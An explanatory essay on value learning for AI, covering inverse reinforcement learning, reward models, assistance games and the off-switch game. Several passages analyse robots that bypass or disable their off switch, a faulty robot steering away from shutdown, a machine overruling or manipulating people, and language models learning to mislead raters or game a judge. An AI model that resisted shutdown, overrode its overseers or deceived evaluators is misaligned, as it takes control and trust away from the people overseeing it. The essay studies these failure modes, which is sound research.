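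This can happen even with a rigorous theorem. In 1967 the physicists Sidney Coleman and Jeffrey Mandula proved that, under five stated conditions, the symmetries of space and time combine only trivially with "internal" symmetries, such as those that exchange one kind of particle for another. Most work on combining them then stopped. Between 1971 and 1974, three groups with other aims combined them nontrivially, using a more general kind of algebra than Coleman and Mandula had tacitly assumed. Mathematicians had introduced this algebra in the mid-1950s. According to Dardashti, the three groups' original papers did not mention the theorem.

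Dardashti concludes that impossibility theorems are more useful at first as guides to what to try next than as reasons to stop. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), a thesis on trustworthy AI, goes further and treats every impossibility result as a design specification. Its model is Arrow's theorem, which shows that no voting method can satisfy a short set of reasonable conditions, so designers of voting methods now choose which condition to relax.

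This is good advice for deciding what to investigate, but it is too generous as a verdict on an abandoned idea. Dardashti's examples are mostly theorems that somebody did get around, and one can say of any refuted idea that somebody may yet find a way around the refutation. The theorems in *Perceptrons* still hold for the machines they describe. Dardashti also accepts that a premise gains support when its alternatives run into trouble. It therefore seems reasonable to let a verdict of failure in principle stand until someone names a premise to drop and a replacement for it. If nobody has tried dropping any of the premises, the verdict should be more tentative.

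### Revival or relabelling

Suppose the plan filter falls out of fashion and three companies later announce that it is back.

| What the company does | Original mechanism? | Original safety claim? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks every plan with a much better detector before the system acts | Yes | Yes | Revival |
| Rewards the planner in training for plans that the detector marks harmless, then removes the detector | No | Yes | Reuse of a part |
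| Deletes offensive words from a chatbot's answers and calls this plan filtering | No | No | Reuse of the name |

In the original design, the system never carried out a harmful plan that the detector caught. In the training version, nothing checks the plans after training, and training rewards any harmful plan that the detector misses. The company still claims that the system never causes serious harm, but it needs a new argument for that claim, even though the change in design may look small.

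Mechanisms change in many small ways, so it is not always obvious whether a new version of an idea still uses the original one. To check, one can go through the original argument from M to P and see whether each step still holds for the new version. Every step still holds if the detector is made faster, but at least one fails if the detector is removed after training.

A relabelled method can still be useful. Deleting offensive words may be what a chatbot's users want, and the training version might be safer than the original. But the success or failure of either method would not be evidence about whether the original plan filter works.

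## Inverse reinforcement learning: inferring values from behaviour

Reinforcement learning starts from a reward and produces behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from somebody's behaviour and the environment they act in, and looks for a reward that explains what they do. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Ng and Russell suggested two uses. A machine could learn a skill by watching an expert, and a scientist could find out what a natural system, such as a foraging animal, is maximising.

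Safety researchers were mainly interested in the second use, with people in place of animals. Designers are bad at writing rewards, as the boat-racing agent showed, but everyone regularly acts on their own values. Researchers hoped a machine could infer those values from behaviour, so that nobody would have to write them down and a powerful planner could safely maximise the inferred values. This depends on how much anyone can learn about values from behaviour.

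### Too many explanations

Ng and Russell assumed that the observed behaviour was optimal, but even then, far too many reward functions fit it. If the reward is always 0, every policy earns 0, so every policy is optimal, including the one the person follows. The same is true of any other constant reward. With a reward of 5 at every step and a discount factor of γ = 0.9, for example, every policy earns 50. A constant reward fits all possible behaviour, so it is useless as a description of what someone wants.

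Early algorithms dealt with this by choosing the reward under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin. A constant reward has a margin of zero, so these algorithms reject it. But people make mistakes. If a driver who wants to get home quickly misses her exit, an algorithm that assumes optimal behaviour has to infer some other goal.

Most later work allows for mistakes with the noisily rational model, which researchers also call Boltzmann rationality. People in this model choose better actions more often, but not always:

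P(a) is proportional to exp(β · Q(s, a))

Here Q(s, a) is the action value, and β measures how reliably people pick the better action. At β = 0 they choose at random, and when β is large they almost always choose the best action. A constant reward now predicts that people choose all actions equally often, which is easy to refute.

Suppose someone picks cake over fruit 73 percent of the time. With two options, the model becomes

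P(cake) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β · gap))

where the gap is Q(cake) − Q(fruit). A probability of 73 percent means that β · gap is 1, but it does not fix β and the gap separately.

| β | Gap | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Prefers cake, and chooses fairly reliably |
| 2 | 0.5 | Prefers cake by less, and chooses more reliably |
| −1 | −1 | Prefers fruit, and usually chooses against their own interest |

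Watching this person for longer would confirm the 73 percent without ruling out any of the three rows. A machine that serves cake is right if β is 1 or 2, since these differ only in the size of the preference, but it is wrong every time if β is −1. In practice, researchers require β to be positive, which is an assumption about the person that the observed choices support no better than its opposite.

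Skalse and Abate (2024) note in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that, if the noisily rational model is exactly right and there is enough data, an algorithm based on it will find a reward that ranks every possible policy in the same order as the true reward does. Under this model, people's mistakes are informative. Someone who always picks cake shows only that they like cake best, but if they occasionally pick fruit by mistake, and very rarely bread, they also show that they like fruit second best.

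### Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what a machine could infer without assuming that people are roughly rational. They describe a person as a pair: a reward R, and a planner p, which is a rule that turns any reward into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's biases and blunders. If the person's actual policy is π, then a pair explains it whenever p(R) = π. The argument has four premises:

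1. The machine knows the environment and the person's entire policy, meaning what they would do in every situation.
2. The policy is its only evidence about the person.
3. Any rule that turns rewards into policies counts as a possible planner.
4. Among the pairs that explain the policy, the machine prefers simpler ones. A pair is simple if a short computer program can write it out.

The first three premises already imply that every reward is possible, because any reward, paired with a planner that ignores it and always outputs π, explains the person's behaviour perfectly. A policy's regret is the amount by which it falls short of the best policy for the true reward. As a result of this ambiguity, whatever policy a machine follows, some reward consistent with the evidence gives it at least half the worst regret that any policy could have.

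One would expect the fourth premise to help, since a planner that ignores its input looks contrived, and a preference for simple explanations usually gets rid of contrived ones. Here it does not. Armstrong and Mindermann give three pairs that explain any policy π:

- a planner that always outputs π, with a reward of 0 for everything
- a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else
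- a planner that takes the action with the *lowest* immediate reward, with a reward of −1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else

A program for any of these pairs needs only a description of π plus a few extra lines. No other pair can have a description much shorter than π's, because feeding a pair's reward to its planner always produces π. All three are therefore about as simple as an explanation can be.

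The most troubling pair combines −R, the negative of the true reward, with a planner that reverses the sign of any reward it receives and then does what the true planner p would do. The two reversals cancel, so this planner also outputs π. Its program is only slightly longer than p's. A preference for simplicity therefore cannot distinguish a person's values from their exact opposite, just as the 73 percent could not distinguish β = 1 from β = −1.

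Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the true pair is more complex than the three contrived ones. In one experiment on anchoring, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. An accurate description of a person's planner would have to include the size of every such bias. Their claim is plausible, but they state it as a conjecture, not a theorem. The main conclusion does not depend on it, because even if the true pair were among the simplest, it and its opposite would still be equally complex.

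The theorem matters in practice, unlike similar results in science. The forum post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* compares R and −R to two physical theories that always make the same predictions. No data will ever change the odds between the theories, but this hardly matters, since a physicist can use either to make predictions. A machine that acts on somebody's values has to choose between R and −R, because they recommend opposite actions. If it starts out believing that R is a thousand times likelier than −R, a lifetime of observation won't change that ratio, so all of its confidence comes from the starting assumption.

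### Which premise to give up

More data cannot help, because the first premise already assumes the machine has data on all possible behaviour. Adjusting the measure of simplicity does not help much either. Armstrong and Mindermann consider counting a program's running time as well as its length, and the pair with zero reward still does well. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude the three contrived pairs. But a combination that uses one contrived pair in half of all situations and another in the rest could still meet this requirement, as could the opposite pair.

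A more promising option is to drop the second premise and look at how the person decides. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, which wins unless Bob holds two particular cards, but he has been betting very confidently. She calls. She may want the money and have calculated from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and have concluded from his confidence that he will. These rewards are exact opposites, but calling is the right move for both. If we could see whether her decision depended on the cards or on Bob's manner, we would know which she wanted. For a human Alice, we would have to know which activity in her brain represents the cards, which is itself a hard problem.

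That leaves the third and fourth premises. Armstrong and Mindermann recommend adding "normative assumptions", which are beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational. Observation cannot establish these, so someone has to supply them. One is that β is positive. It excludes the opposite pair in the cake example, and few people would object to it.

The theorem therefore shows that values cannot, even in principle, be recovered from behaviour and a preference for simplicity alone. It does not rule out recovering them with the help of normative assumptions, as long as we can find ones that are accurate enough.

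### When the model of the person is slightly wrong

The noisily rational model is not very accurate. Suppose somebody wants to give up smoking but accepts 90 percent of the cigarettes people offer. With β = 1, the model gives accepting a reward ln 9, or about 2.2, higher than refusing. Further observation makes this estimate more precise but doesn't correct it, because the model treats mistakes as random and this person keeps making the same one.

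*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* mentions two ways researchers have tried to improve the model of behaviour: adding known biases by hand and learning the model from data. Neither will ever give a perfect model of a person, so it matters how much a small error in the model distorts the inferred values. If a slightly wrong model gave only slightly wrong values, we could keep improving it until the values were good enough.

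Skalse and Abate tried to find out whether this is so, which required a way to measure how far apart two rewards are. Their measure removes the parts of a reward that don't affect how it ranks policies, then scales the rest to a standard size. Simple subtraction would not work, because doubling a reward changes every number in it but no decision. The distance is 0 if two rewards rank all policies identically, about 0.71 if they are unrelated, and 1 if they are exact opposites.

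The results are mostly discouraging. A wrong value of β does no harm if its sign is right. But if the algorithm is even slightly wrong about the discount γ or about how actions change the world, nobody can guarantee a distance below 0.5.

For example, a person with a discount factor of γ = 0.91 might stay out of a room because entering is worth −9 to them. An algorithm that assumes γ = 0.90 could infer a reward of −909 for entering and +1,000 for leaving one step later, since −909 + 0.90 × 1,000 = −9. With the person's real discount factor, the same rewards come to −909 + 0.91 × 1,000 = +1, so a robot that maximised them using that factor would enter. When the rewards are larger, a smaller error can cause the same reversal. With rewards of −90,009 and +100,000, a real discount factor of 0.9001 is enough. People's discount factors are hard to measure, and published estimates vary fairly widely.

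Skalse and Abate also show that tiny errors in the observed policy can matter. Someone who picks cake 50.5 percent of the time and someone who picks it 49.5 percent of the time have opposite preferences, but even after 10,000 observed choices the typical sampling error is half a percentage point. With β = 1, the difference in value between the options is only 0.02, so getting the preference backwards would barely matter to this person. With β = 0.01, the same choices imply a difference of 2. Since we can't infer β from the choices, we can't tell whether the mistake is trivial.

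These theorems concern guarantees, so they show that some reward leads to a large error, not that typical ones do. An algorithm that preferred small numbers would have explained the empty room with a plain −9 and been right. Skalse and Abate accept that ruling out strange rewards in advance might avoid some of the results. It is hard to do this without also ruling out the true reward, because a large penalty now followed by a slightly larger benefit later is not so strange, and studying for an exam is rather like that. Their later paper, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), covers both errors in the model and the older problem of several rewards fitting the same behaviour.

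Skalse and Abate's warning applies only when the technique is used to find out what somebody values, since the inferred reward then has to be right. A reward inferred in order to copy an expert doesn't have to match what the expert wants, as long as it leads to better copying.

### Asking for comparisons

The reward models used to train today's chatbots are closely related to inverse reinforcement learning. They relate scores to a person's preferences using the noisily rational model with two options and β = 1, so a one-point lead again means a 73 percent chance that the person prefers the higher-scoring response.

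Sun and van der Schaar (2025) review this connection in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*. They describe text generation as a reinforcement learning problem in which nothing supplies a reward, so developers have to learn one from human data. Inverse reinforcement learning learns the reward from examples of behaviour, while learning from comparisons uses judgements about which of two outputs is better.

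Comparisons avoid some of the problems that Skalse and Abate found. A rater looks at two finished answers, so the algorithm needs no assumptions about how the rater discounts the future or what they expect an action to lead to. It still has to assume that raters make only random mistakes. If they choose a confident wrong answer over a hesitant correct one 73 percent of the time, the reward model scores the confident answer 1 point higher. The raters may value confidence, or they may want the truth but be easy to mislead. In the second case, a language model that optimises the score will learn to mislead them. The comparisons are the same in both cases, which is Armstrong and Mindermann's problem on a smaller scale.

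### Learning rewards from written examples

Researchers have also applied inverse reinforcement learning proper to language models, with examples of good text as the behaviour to learn from. The usual way to learn from such examples is fine-tuning, which trains a pretrained model further on them to raise the probability of each correct next token. Fine-tuning treats each token separately. When the model later writes by itself, one odd choice leads to text unlike the examples, and errors can accumulate.

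Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, from Google DeepMind, found a cheap way to take the rest of the text into account. For each token in the examples, their method minimises

−log π(a|s) + λ · (v(s) + log π(a|s) − γ · v(s′))²

The first term is ordinary fine-tuning, which is all that remains when λ is 0. In the second, v(s) is the model's own estimate of how much reward will follow from the text so far, and s′ is that text with the next token added. This term pushes the model to give high probability to tokens that lead to text with a high v. Nobody supplies a reward, but researchers can calculate the one that the trained model implies.

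They tested this on models with 250 million to 3 billion parameters, on summaries, translation and school mathematics problems. It did as well as ordinary fine-tuning or somewhat better, and the outputs were more varied. It was also fast enough to be practical. Classical algorithms had to solve a complete reinforcement learning problem before each adjustment of the reward. With this method, a training step for the largest model took 1,355 milliseconds, compared with 1,031 for ordinary fine-tuning. Generating fresh text at each step, as many earlier methods require, would have added another 1,823 milliseconds.

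Wulfmeier and colleagues had no true reward to compare the inferred rewards with, so they checked whether texts with higher inferred rewards also scored better on standard measures. For a version that also trained on some of the model's own outputs, the rank correlation (1 for the same order, 0 for no relation) was 0.64 with a measure of summary quality, 0.43 with a measure of translation quality and 0.17 with correct answers in mathematics. For ordinary fine-tuning, all three correlations were close to zero. The method clearly extracts something useful about the task, but the summary measure counts words shared with a reference summary, so a high correlation with it is not evidence about what the writers of the examples valued.

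Cheng, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Reward Scaling for LLM Alignment*, use the technique for safety training. Their method, DR-IRL, appeared at the ICLR machine learning conference in 2026. It has three stages:

1. For each of seven categories of harm, such as insults or crime, they take 1,000 harmful requests from existing collections. The language model itself writes a demonstration for each, consisting of a few short reasoning steps and a refusal.
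2. They train a reward model for each category by inverse reinforcement learning. The reward model learns to score the demonstrations above the answers that the current policy gives, while the policy learns to close the gap without moving too far from a reference model.
3. They train the language model against these rewards with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to each request and scores each one relative to the group's average. DR-IRL multiplies these scores by a weight that depends on how far the model's answer is from the demonstration and how large the reward gap is.

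The second stage resembles training on comparisons, except that no person compares anything. The demonstration wins by definition.

Cheng and colleagues report results with and without the weights. StrongReject tests how well a model resists jailbreaks (prompts written to get round its safety training) and is scored from 0 to 1. The WildChat figure is the share of highly toxic requests that the model refuses. GSM8k is a set of school mathematics problems.

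| Model and test | Before training | GRPO | With inverse RL | With inverse RL and weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, StrongReject | 0.41 | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, WildChat | 48% | 56% | 68% | 74% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8k | 86% | 82% | 87% | 88% |
| Qwen-2-7B, StrongReject | 0.38 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.88 |
| Qwen-2-7B, WildChat | 47% | 56% | 72% | 82% |
| Qwen-2-7B, GSM8k | 87% | 83% | 87% | 90% |

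The full method does better than GRPO in every row, and both models get slightly better at mathematics instead of worse. It is less clear how much of this is due to inverse reinforcement learning. On Qwen, it accounts for 0.08 of the 0.36 improvement over GRPO on StrongReject, and the weights account for the rest. Without the weights, Qwen scores well below STAIR, a rival method that reaches 0.85. The plain GRPO models also trained on a different dataset, so some of the gain may come from the new demonstrations. Even with the full method, the Llama model still failed to refuse about 35 percent of the time under one jailbreak method.

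The first stage of DR-IRL matters most for the question of values, because the "behaviour" it learns from is a set of refusals that a language model wrote to a template. The researchers had already decided that refusing was right, and the inferred reward encodes that decision. The method seems effective for training a model to refuse, but it does not discover what people want.

### Can a language model supply the missing assumptions?

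Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people routinely infer what others want from their behaviour, which their theorem seems to rule out. We notice that a friend is spending more than she means to, or that a colleague is putting off a decision out of fear, and different observers often agree. The theorem applies to human observers too, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share normative assumptions they did not learn from observation.

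At the time, nobody could write those assumptions down in a form a machine could use. A large language model may make writing them down unnecessary. Its training text contains many examples of people explaining one another's actions, including which ones were mistakes. Given a description of someone who accepts most cigarettes but keeps throwing away the packet, it will probably answer that this person is trying to quit. A designer could use such answers, instead of the noisily rational model, to decide which pairs of planner and reward are plausible.

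The reply is that the language model learned all this from text, and writing is behaviour too. Writing "I wish I didn't smoke" is another action in the person's policy. The opposite pair explains it equally well, because its planner is constructed to produce the same words. Pretraining on more text would not help, because the theorem holds even with unlimited data on behaviour.

This reply is right about the evidence, but it does not defeat the proposal. A designer who relies on the language model assumes, roughly, that what people write about each other's motives and mistakes is mostly correct. No amount of text can establish this, so it is the kind of normative assumption that the theorem shows is necessary. It is also short, and most people would accept it. The language model then supplies the many particular judgements that nobody could have listed by hand. Similarly, a trainee can learn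 to mark essays as her teacher does by studying marked essays, though no number of them would prove that the teacher's standards are right.

So the language model makes one way around the theorem much more practical, though it does not refute the theorem. The new premise may still not be accurate enough. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that American and Indian participants explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, that the order of survey questions changes what people say about their own values, and that people overlook their own biases. A language model would learn these errors too. Skalse and Abate's results mean we cannot assume small errors will stay small. A system that optimises hard against the model's judgements will also tend to find the cases where they are wrong, as happens with any reward model.

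A reasonable first test would use experiments in which people make well-documented mistakes and researchers know what the participants want because they set the payoffs. Researchers could then check whether a language model's judgements recover the payoffs better than the noisily rational model does. The experiments would need to be new, since the language model may have been trained on textbook descriptions of existing ones. Success would be encouraging, but situations that people have never written about would be harder, and a powerful system would most need to get our values right in those situations.

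### The technique and the plan

Inverse reinforcement learning has come back as a technique. It was held back largely because the old algorithms needed too much computation, and methods like that of Wulfmeier and colleagues need much less. But current work mostly leaves out the original safety claim and uses the inferred reward as a step towards better text. Sun and van der Schaar use "alignment" interchangeably with "post-training", by which they mean optimising a pretrained model to gain specific capabilities. A paper can therefore apply inverse reinforcement learning to alignment, in this sense, without trying to find out what anyone values.

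The plan to recover human values has not returned in the same way. Inferring values from behaviour alone still fails in principle. The version that adds normative assumptions deserves another look, because it lacked a source for those assumptions and language models now offer one, though of unknown quality.

Even a machine that knew someone's reward exactly could have reason to take over their choices, as Armstrong and Mindermann point out in an appendix. If the person's own choices would earn them 60 points out of a possible 100, a machine that simply maximises the reward will do better by choosing for them, using manipulation if necessary. To avoid this, the inferred reward would have to include how much people care about deciding for themselves, which Armstrong and Mindermann's formalism does not yet capture. Assistance games approach this differently, by having the person and the machine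 act together instead of having one watch the other.

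## Assistance games: machines that are unsure of the goal

A machine that watched people every morning could correctly infer that they want coffee. If it then adopted their reward as its own, it would want coffee too, which wouldn't help them. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses this example to show that a machine should aim to satisfy a person's reward, not copy it. The paper also points out that inverse reinforcement learning assumes people act as if they were alone. Someone who wants help making coffee would do better to teach the robot, for example by showing it where the spare supplies are. An assistance game includes both the person's teaching and the robot's help.

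### One reward, two players

The game has two players, a human and a robot, and four ingredients:

- the possible states of the world, and how the players' actions change them
- the actions open to each player
- a reward that depends on the state, on both players' actions and on a parameter θ, which stands for what the human wants
- a prior, meaning the probability of each θ at the start

Both players receive the same reward, but only the human knows θ. The robot has to work it out from what the human does.

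In one of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' examples, the players make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ, with θ between 0 and 1. The human first makes two items, and the robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.52 and the robot initially considers every value equally likely. A human who ignored the robot would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. The robot would conclude that θ is above 0.5, and probably around 0.75, so it would make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. If she makes one of each instead, her items are worth 0.04 less, but if the robot takes this to mean she has no strong preference, it makes 50 of each, worth 50. Her best strategy is to make one of each whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55. The human teaches and the robot learns, without being told to, because this raises the reward they share.

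### The off switch

The same four researchers applied this idea to shutdown in *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016). In the game, a robot has a plan but does not know how valuable the plan is to the human. The robot can carry out the plan immediately, switch itself off, or announce the plan and wait while the human decides whether to press the off switch.

Suppose the robot gives a 60 percent chance to the plan being worth +10 and a 40 percent chance to −10. If the human always decides correctly, the options are worth:

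- acting: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2
- switching off: 0
- deferring: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Deferring is best because the human stops the plan only when it is harmful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, with a rational human, deferring is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the robot thinks the plan could be good or bad. This works only if the human's decision depends on the plan's value. If a coin toss controlled the switch, waiting would be worth 1, and the robot would do better to act.

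People sometimes press the switch when they shouldn't, or fail to press it when they should. If the human errs with probability e, deferring is worth

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 + 0.4 × e × (−10) = 6 − 10e

This is less than 2 once e exceeds 0.4, so the robot stops deferring. A robot that is certain the plan is worth +10 expects 10 from acting and 10 − 10e from deferring, so even a tiny chance of human error is a reason to bypass the switch. More generally, if the robot gives the plan a probability p of being good, acting is worth 20p − 10 and deferring is worth 10p − 10e. Deferring beats acting only when 1 − p is greater than e, which means the robot is more likely to be wrong about the plan than the human is.

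A robot is sometimes right not to let a person switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where the car should not give the toddler an off switch. They also show that designers cannot simply add uncertainty to make a robot more deferential, because a robot that is less sure than its evidence warrants is less useful. The loss grows with the number of actions the robot can choose from.

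Later versions of the off-switch game keep the main result. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) solves the game for any beliefs and any pattern of human error. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) adds messages from the human to the machine about her preferences. The machine leaves its off switch enabled only if it is uncertain about those preferences.

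### When the machine has learned enough

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) objected that this kind of deference is temporary, a problem they call "fully updated deference". A machine that is unsure what people want has a reason to learn everything it can from them, but after that it has no further reason to defer.

For example, suppose the human errs 10 percent of the time, and the robot has studied her for so long that it gives its plan a 95 percent chance of being good. She objects. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the plan is good is now

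(0.95 × 0.1) / (0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.9) ≈ 0.68

So the robot concludes that she has probably made a mistake, and it would rather go ahead. If it had started at 60 percent, the same objection would have lowered its estimate to 14 percent, and it would have stopped. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention a related limitation, that the human's decision is the robot's only source of information in their game. A robot with other sources might disable the switch, consult those sources, and then decide for itself.

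Defenders of assistance games reply that overruling the human is in her interest if the robot's probabilities are accurate. In the example, acting is worth 9 to her on average and deferring is worth 8.5, so requiring the robot to defer would serve her slightly worse.

This reply seems right, but it depends on the AI's probabilities being accurate. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a popular account of the dispute between MIRI and Russell's group at Berkeley, describes a hypothetical AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. The AI is unsure only about the colour. If its prior gives zero probability to people not wanting paperclips, nothing they say or do can persuade it to stop.

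### When the prior is wrong

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) works through a case like this. A robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. There is a 10 percent chance that a programmer has made a sign error, so that the robot's reward function values the risky action at 2 + 52θ. A robot with this error expects 2 or 54 from the risky action and always takes it, whatever the human recommends. The human therefore loses 50 in the 5 percent of games where the robot has the error and θ is 1, which lowers her average by 2.5. The other 95 percent of games can raise it by at most 1.9, so she loses on average however she plays.

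Carey then adds an off switch that the human can press after the risky action has begun. The switch does not help, because the faulty robot values shutdown at 0 and finishing at 2 or more. Next he makes the robot obey shutdown commands without weighing them up. The human can now order the safe action and shut down any robot that does something else, which earns her 0.9 on average. But the faulty robot will avoid the situations in which the command works if it can.

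Rewarding the robot for accepting shutdown has problems too. If the reward is large, a robot with the correct reward function also shuts down and achieves nothing. If the reward exactly equals what the robot would otherwise have received, the robot will disable the switch for even a slight gain, such as being able to use the switch's parts for something else.

Carey concludes that an off switch is for cases where every other precaution has failed. It should therefore depend on as little as possible, such as one small module that people have checked, and not on an entire prior and reward function being right.

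One response is to make the robot's model broader. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017) reports that a robot whose model leaves out something the human cares about obeys too little, while a robot whose model includes irrelevant extras obeys more. Designers should therefore err towards including too much. The paper also argues that a robot with a complete model should almost always obey the first order it receives, so a robot inclined to disobey that order has probably missed something and should be more obedient. Carey replies that proposals of this kind protect the robot against some errors but leave it exposed to the rest, such as sign errors, which are not missing features.

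Language models could help with the prior. A set of goals described in ordinary language can cover far more of what people care about than a list of numerical features, and it would be hard to leave out a simple preference such as not wanting paperclips. So if the aim is a helpful assistant, a poor prior is a problem of conditions, which have improved. But assistance games were also meant to provide an off switch that works because the machine is uncertain. If people need the switch because the machine's beliefs are wrong, they cannot rely on those same beliefs to make the machine respect it, so the idea fails in principle as a substitute for an independent off switch.

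### Beliefs about beliefs

Most researchers had a more practical reason to avoid assistance games: they could not solve them. A chess program plans from the position on the board, but a robot in an assistance game has to plan from both the state of the world and its own belief, which is the probability it gives to each θ. It also has to consider how every possible human action would change that belief.

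Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the two players can be treated as a single planner that cannot see θ. This made the problem much simpler, but at each step the planner still has to choose a rule for what the human should do under every possible θ. With 5 human actions and 20 possible goals, there are 5²⁰ such rules, or about 95 trillion. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) removed this exponential factor by using the fact that the human has full information. Its method also works with humans who are not perfectly rational. Experiments still stayed small, usually with about ten possible goals or fewer.

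More realistic assumptions make the problem harder. People often don't know what they want until they try it. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019), by Lawrence Chan and three colleagues, models this with a row of slot machines whose payout rates nobody knows at first. In each round, the human suggests a machine based on past payouts, and the robot, which sees the suggestions but not the payouts, decides which machine to play. The robot now has to estimate what the human believes about the machines. After ten plays on each of ten machines, each machine may have paid out 0 to 10 times. That gives 11¹⁰ combinations, or about 26 billion, and each could leave the human with different beliefs.

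Chan began this work as an intern at Berkeley in 2017. He trained a neural network with a memory to play the robot's part in simulation, so he did not have to write the beliefs down. For some of the small test problems, he ran a conventional solver for hours and confirmed that the network's strategy was optimal.

In an April 2026 retrospective on the project, Chan said he thought essentially nobody in AI safety had built on it, mainly because assistance games in general never caught on. By 2022 developers had settled on reinforcement learning from human feedback, which has no human acting alongside the AI and does not explicitly represent uncertainty about what people want. Chan concluded that assistance games were too hard to apply to large models and complicated settings. He also thought they had not been very fruitful as theory, and that people had largely abandoned the study of reward-learning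 formalisms "for a reason".

Better tools could resolve the practical complaint, and Chan notes that his own workaround, novel in 2017, is now fairly standard. The theoretical complaint is harder to assess. The off-switch game, which can be solved by hand, produced a clear rule for when deference is worthwhile. It is less obvious what anyone learned from the versions that needed heavy computation.

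### Building houses in Minecraft

Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) tackled the computational obstacle in *AssistanceZero*. In their game, a human builds a house in a simplified version of Minecraft, a video game in which players place and break blocks. An assistant tries to help without seeing the plan. The grid measures 11 × 10 × 10, with ten block types including air, which allows more than 20,000 actions and roughly 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. Both players gain 1 point for each correct change to a block and lose 1 for each incorrect change.

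The first attempt used PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and it failed. Early in training, an assistant that doesn't know the plan mostly places blocks wrongly and loses points, so it learns to do almost nothing. After much tuning, the best PPO assistant built 7 percent of the house.

AssistanceZero separates guessing the plan from acting on the guess. It extends AlphaZero, and so combines a neural network with search. The network has four outputs:

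- which action looks promising
- how much reward is likely to follow
- which type of block the plan has at each location, as a set of probabilities
- what the human will probably do next

The search uses the last two to simulate what would happen after each action. With the same simulated human, this assistant built 27 percent of the house and reduced the human's actions from 200 to 158.

Training also required a realistic simulated human. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people building houses over 18 sessions and compared several models with them. After five minutes, real people had finished 42 percent of a house. A model trained to act noisily rationally had finished 96 percent, and one that only imitated the recordings had finished 17 percent. A model that combined imitation with search came closest, at 44 percent. The noisily rational model also predicted people's individual actions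 least accurately, which is another reason to distrust it as an account of human behaviour.

They used this better simulated human to compare AssistanceZero with two assistants modelled on common ways of training language models. One learned to predict what a human builder would do next, much as a code-completion tool does. The other also learned to imitate an expert human assistant.

| Assistant | Human's actions | Share of house built by assistant |
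|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – |
| Prediction | 240 | 2.3% |
| Prediction and imitation | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26.0% |

Sixteen people then each built a house four times, in varying order: alone, with the imitation assistant, with AssistanceZero and with a human expert. They rated the imitation assistant's helpfulness 1.7 out of 5, AssistanceZero's 3.1 and the expert's 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Several were impressed that AssistanceZero learned from corrections. For example, when somebody broke one block of a wall that was too high, it removed the other extra blocks.

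This result convincingly answers the claim that assistance games cannot be solved beyond toy problems. It does not show that they beat reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Laidlaw and colleagues left out because it is hard to judge a single action, such as a step to the left, in isolation. It also does not test what happens when the prior is wrong, since the test houses came from the same collection as the training houses.

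Laidlaw and colleagues also outline how to train a language model this way. Chat messages would be the actions, and a written description of a task would be the hidden goal. One language model would play the user, and another would judge whether the assistant had completed the task. An assistant trained over whole conversations would have a reason to ask clarifying questions, and it would not be rewarded for fooling the simulated user unless it also fooled the judge. But Goodhart's law would apply to the judge, so the assistant could learn to get good scores without completing the task.

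### Helping without working out the goal

An assistant might be able to do without beliefs about the user's goals, which are hard to track. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) trains coding assistants to increase the user's "empowerment", which measures how much a person's next action influences what happens later. When the next few words of a program are obvious, typing them gives the user little influence, so the assistant should write them and then stop.

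To create training examples, they take a program and find the longest continuation whose probability under a language model meets a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.8 and the next four tokens have probabilities of 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 and 0.4. The first three together have a probability of 0.86, and adding the fourth lowers this to 0.34, so the assistant learns to write the first three tokens and leave the fourth to the user.

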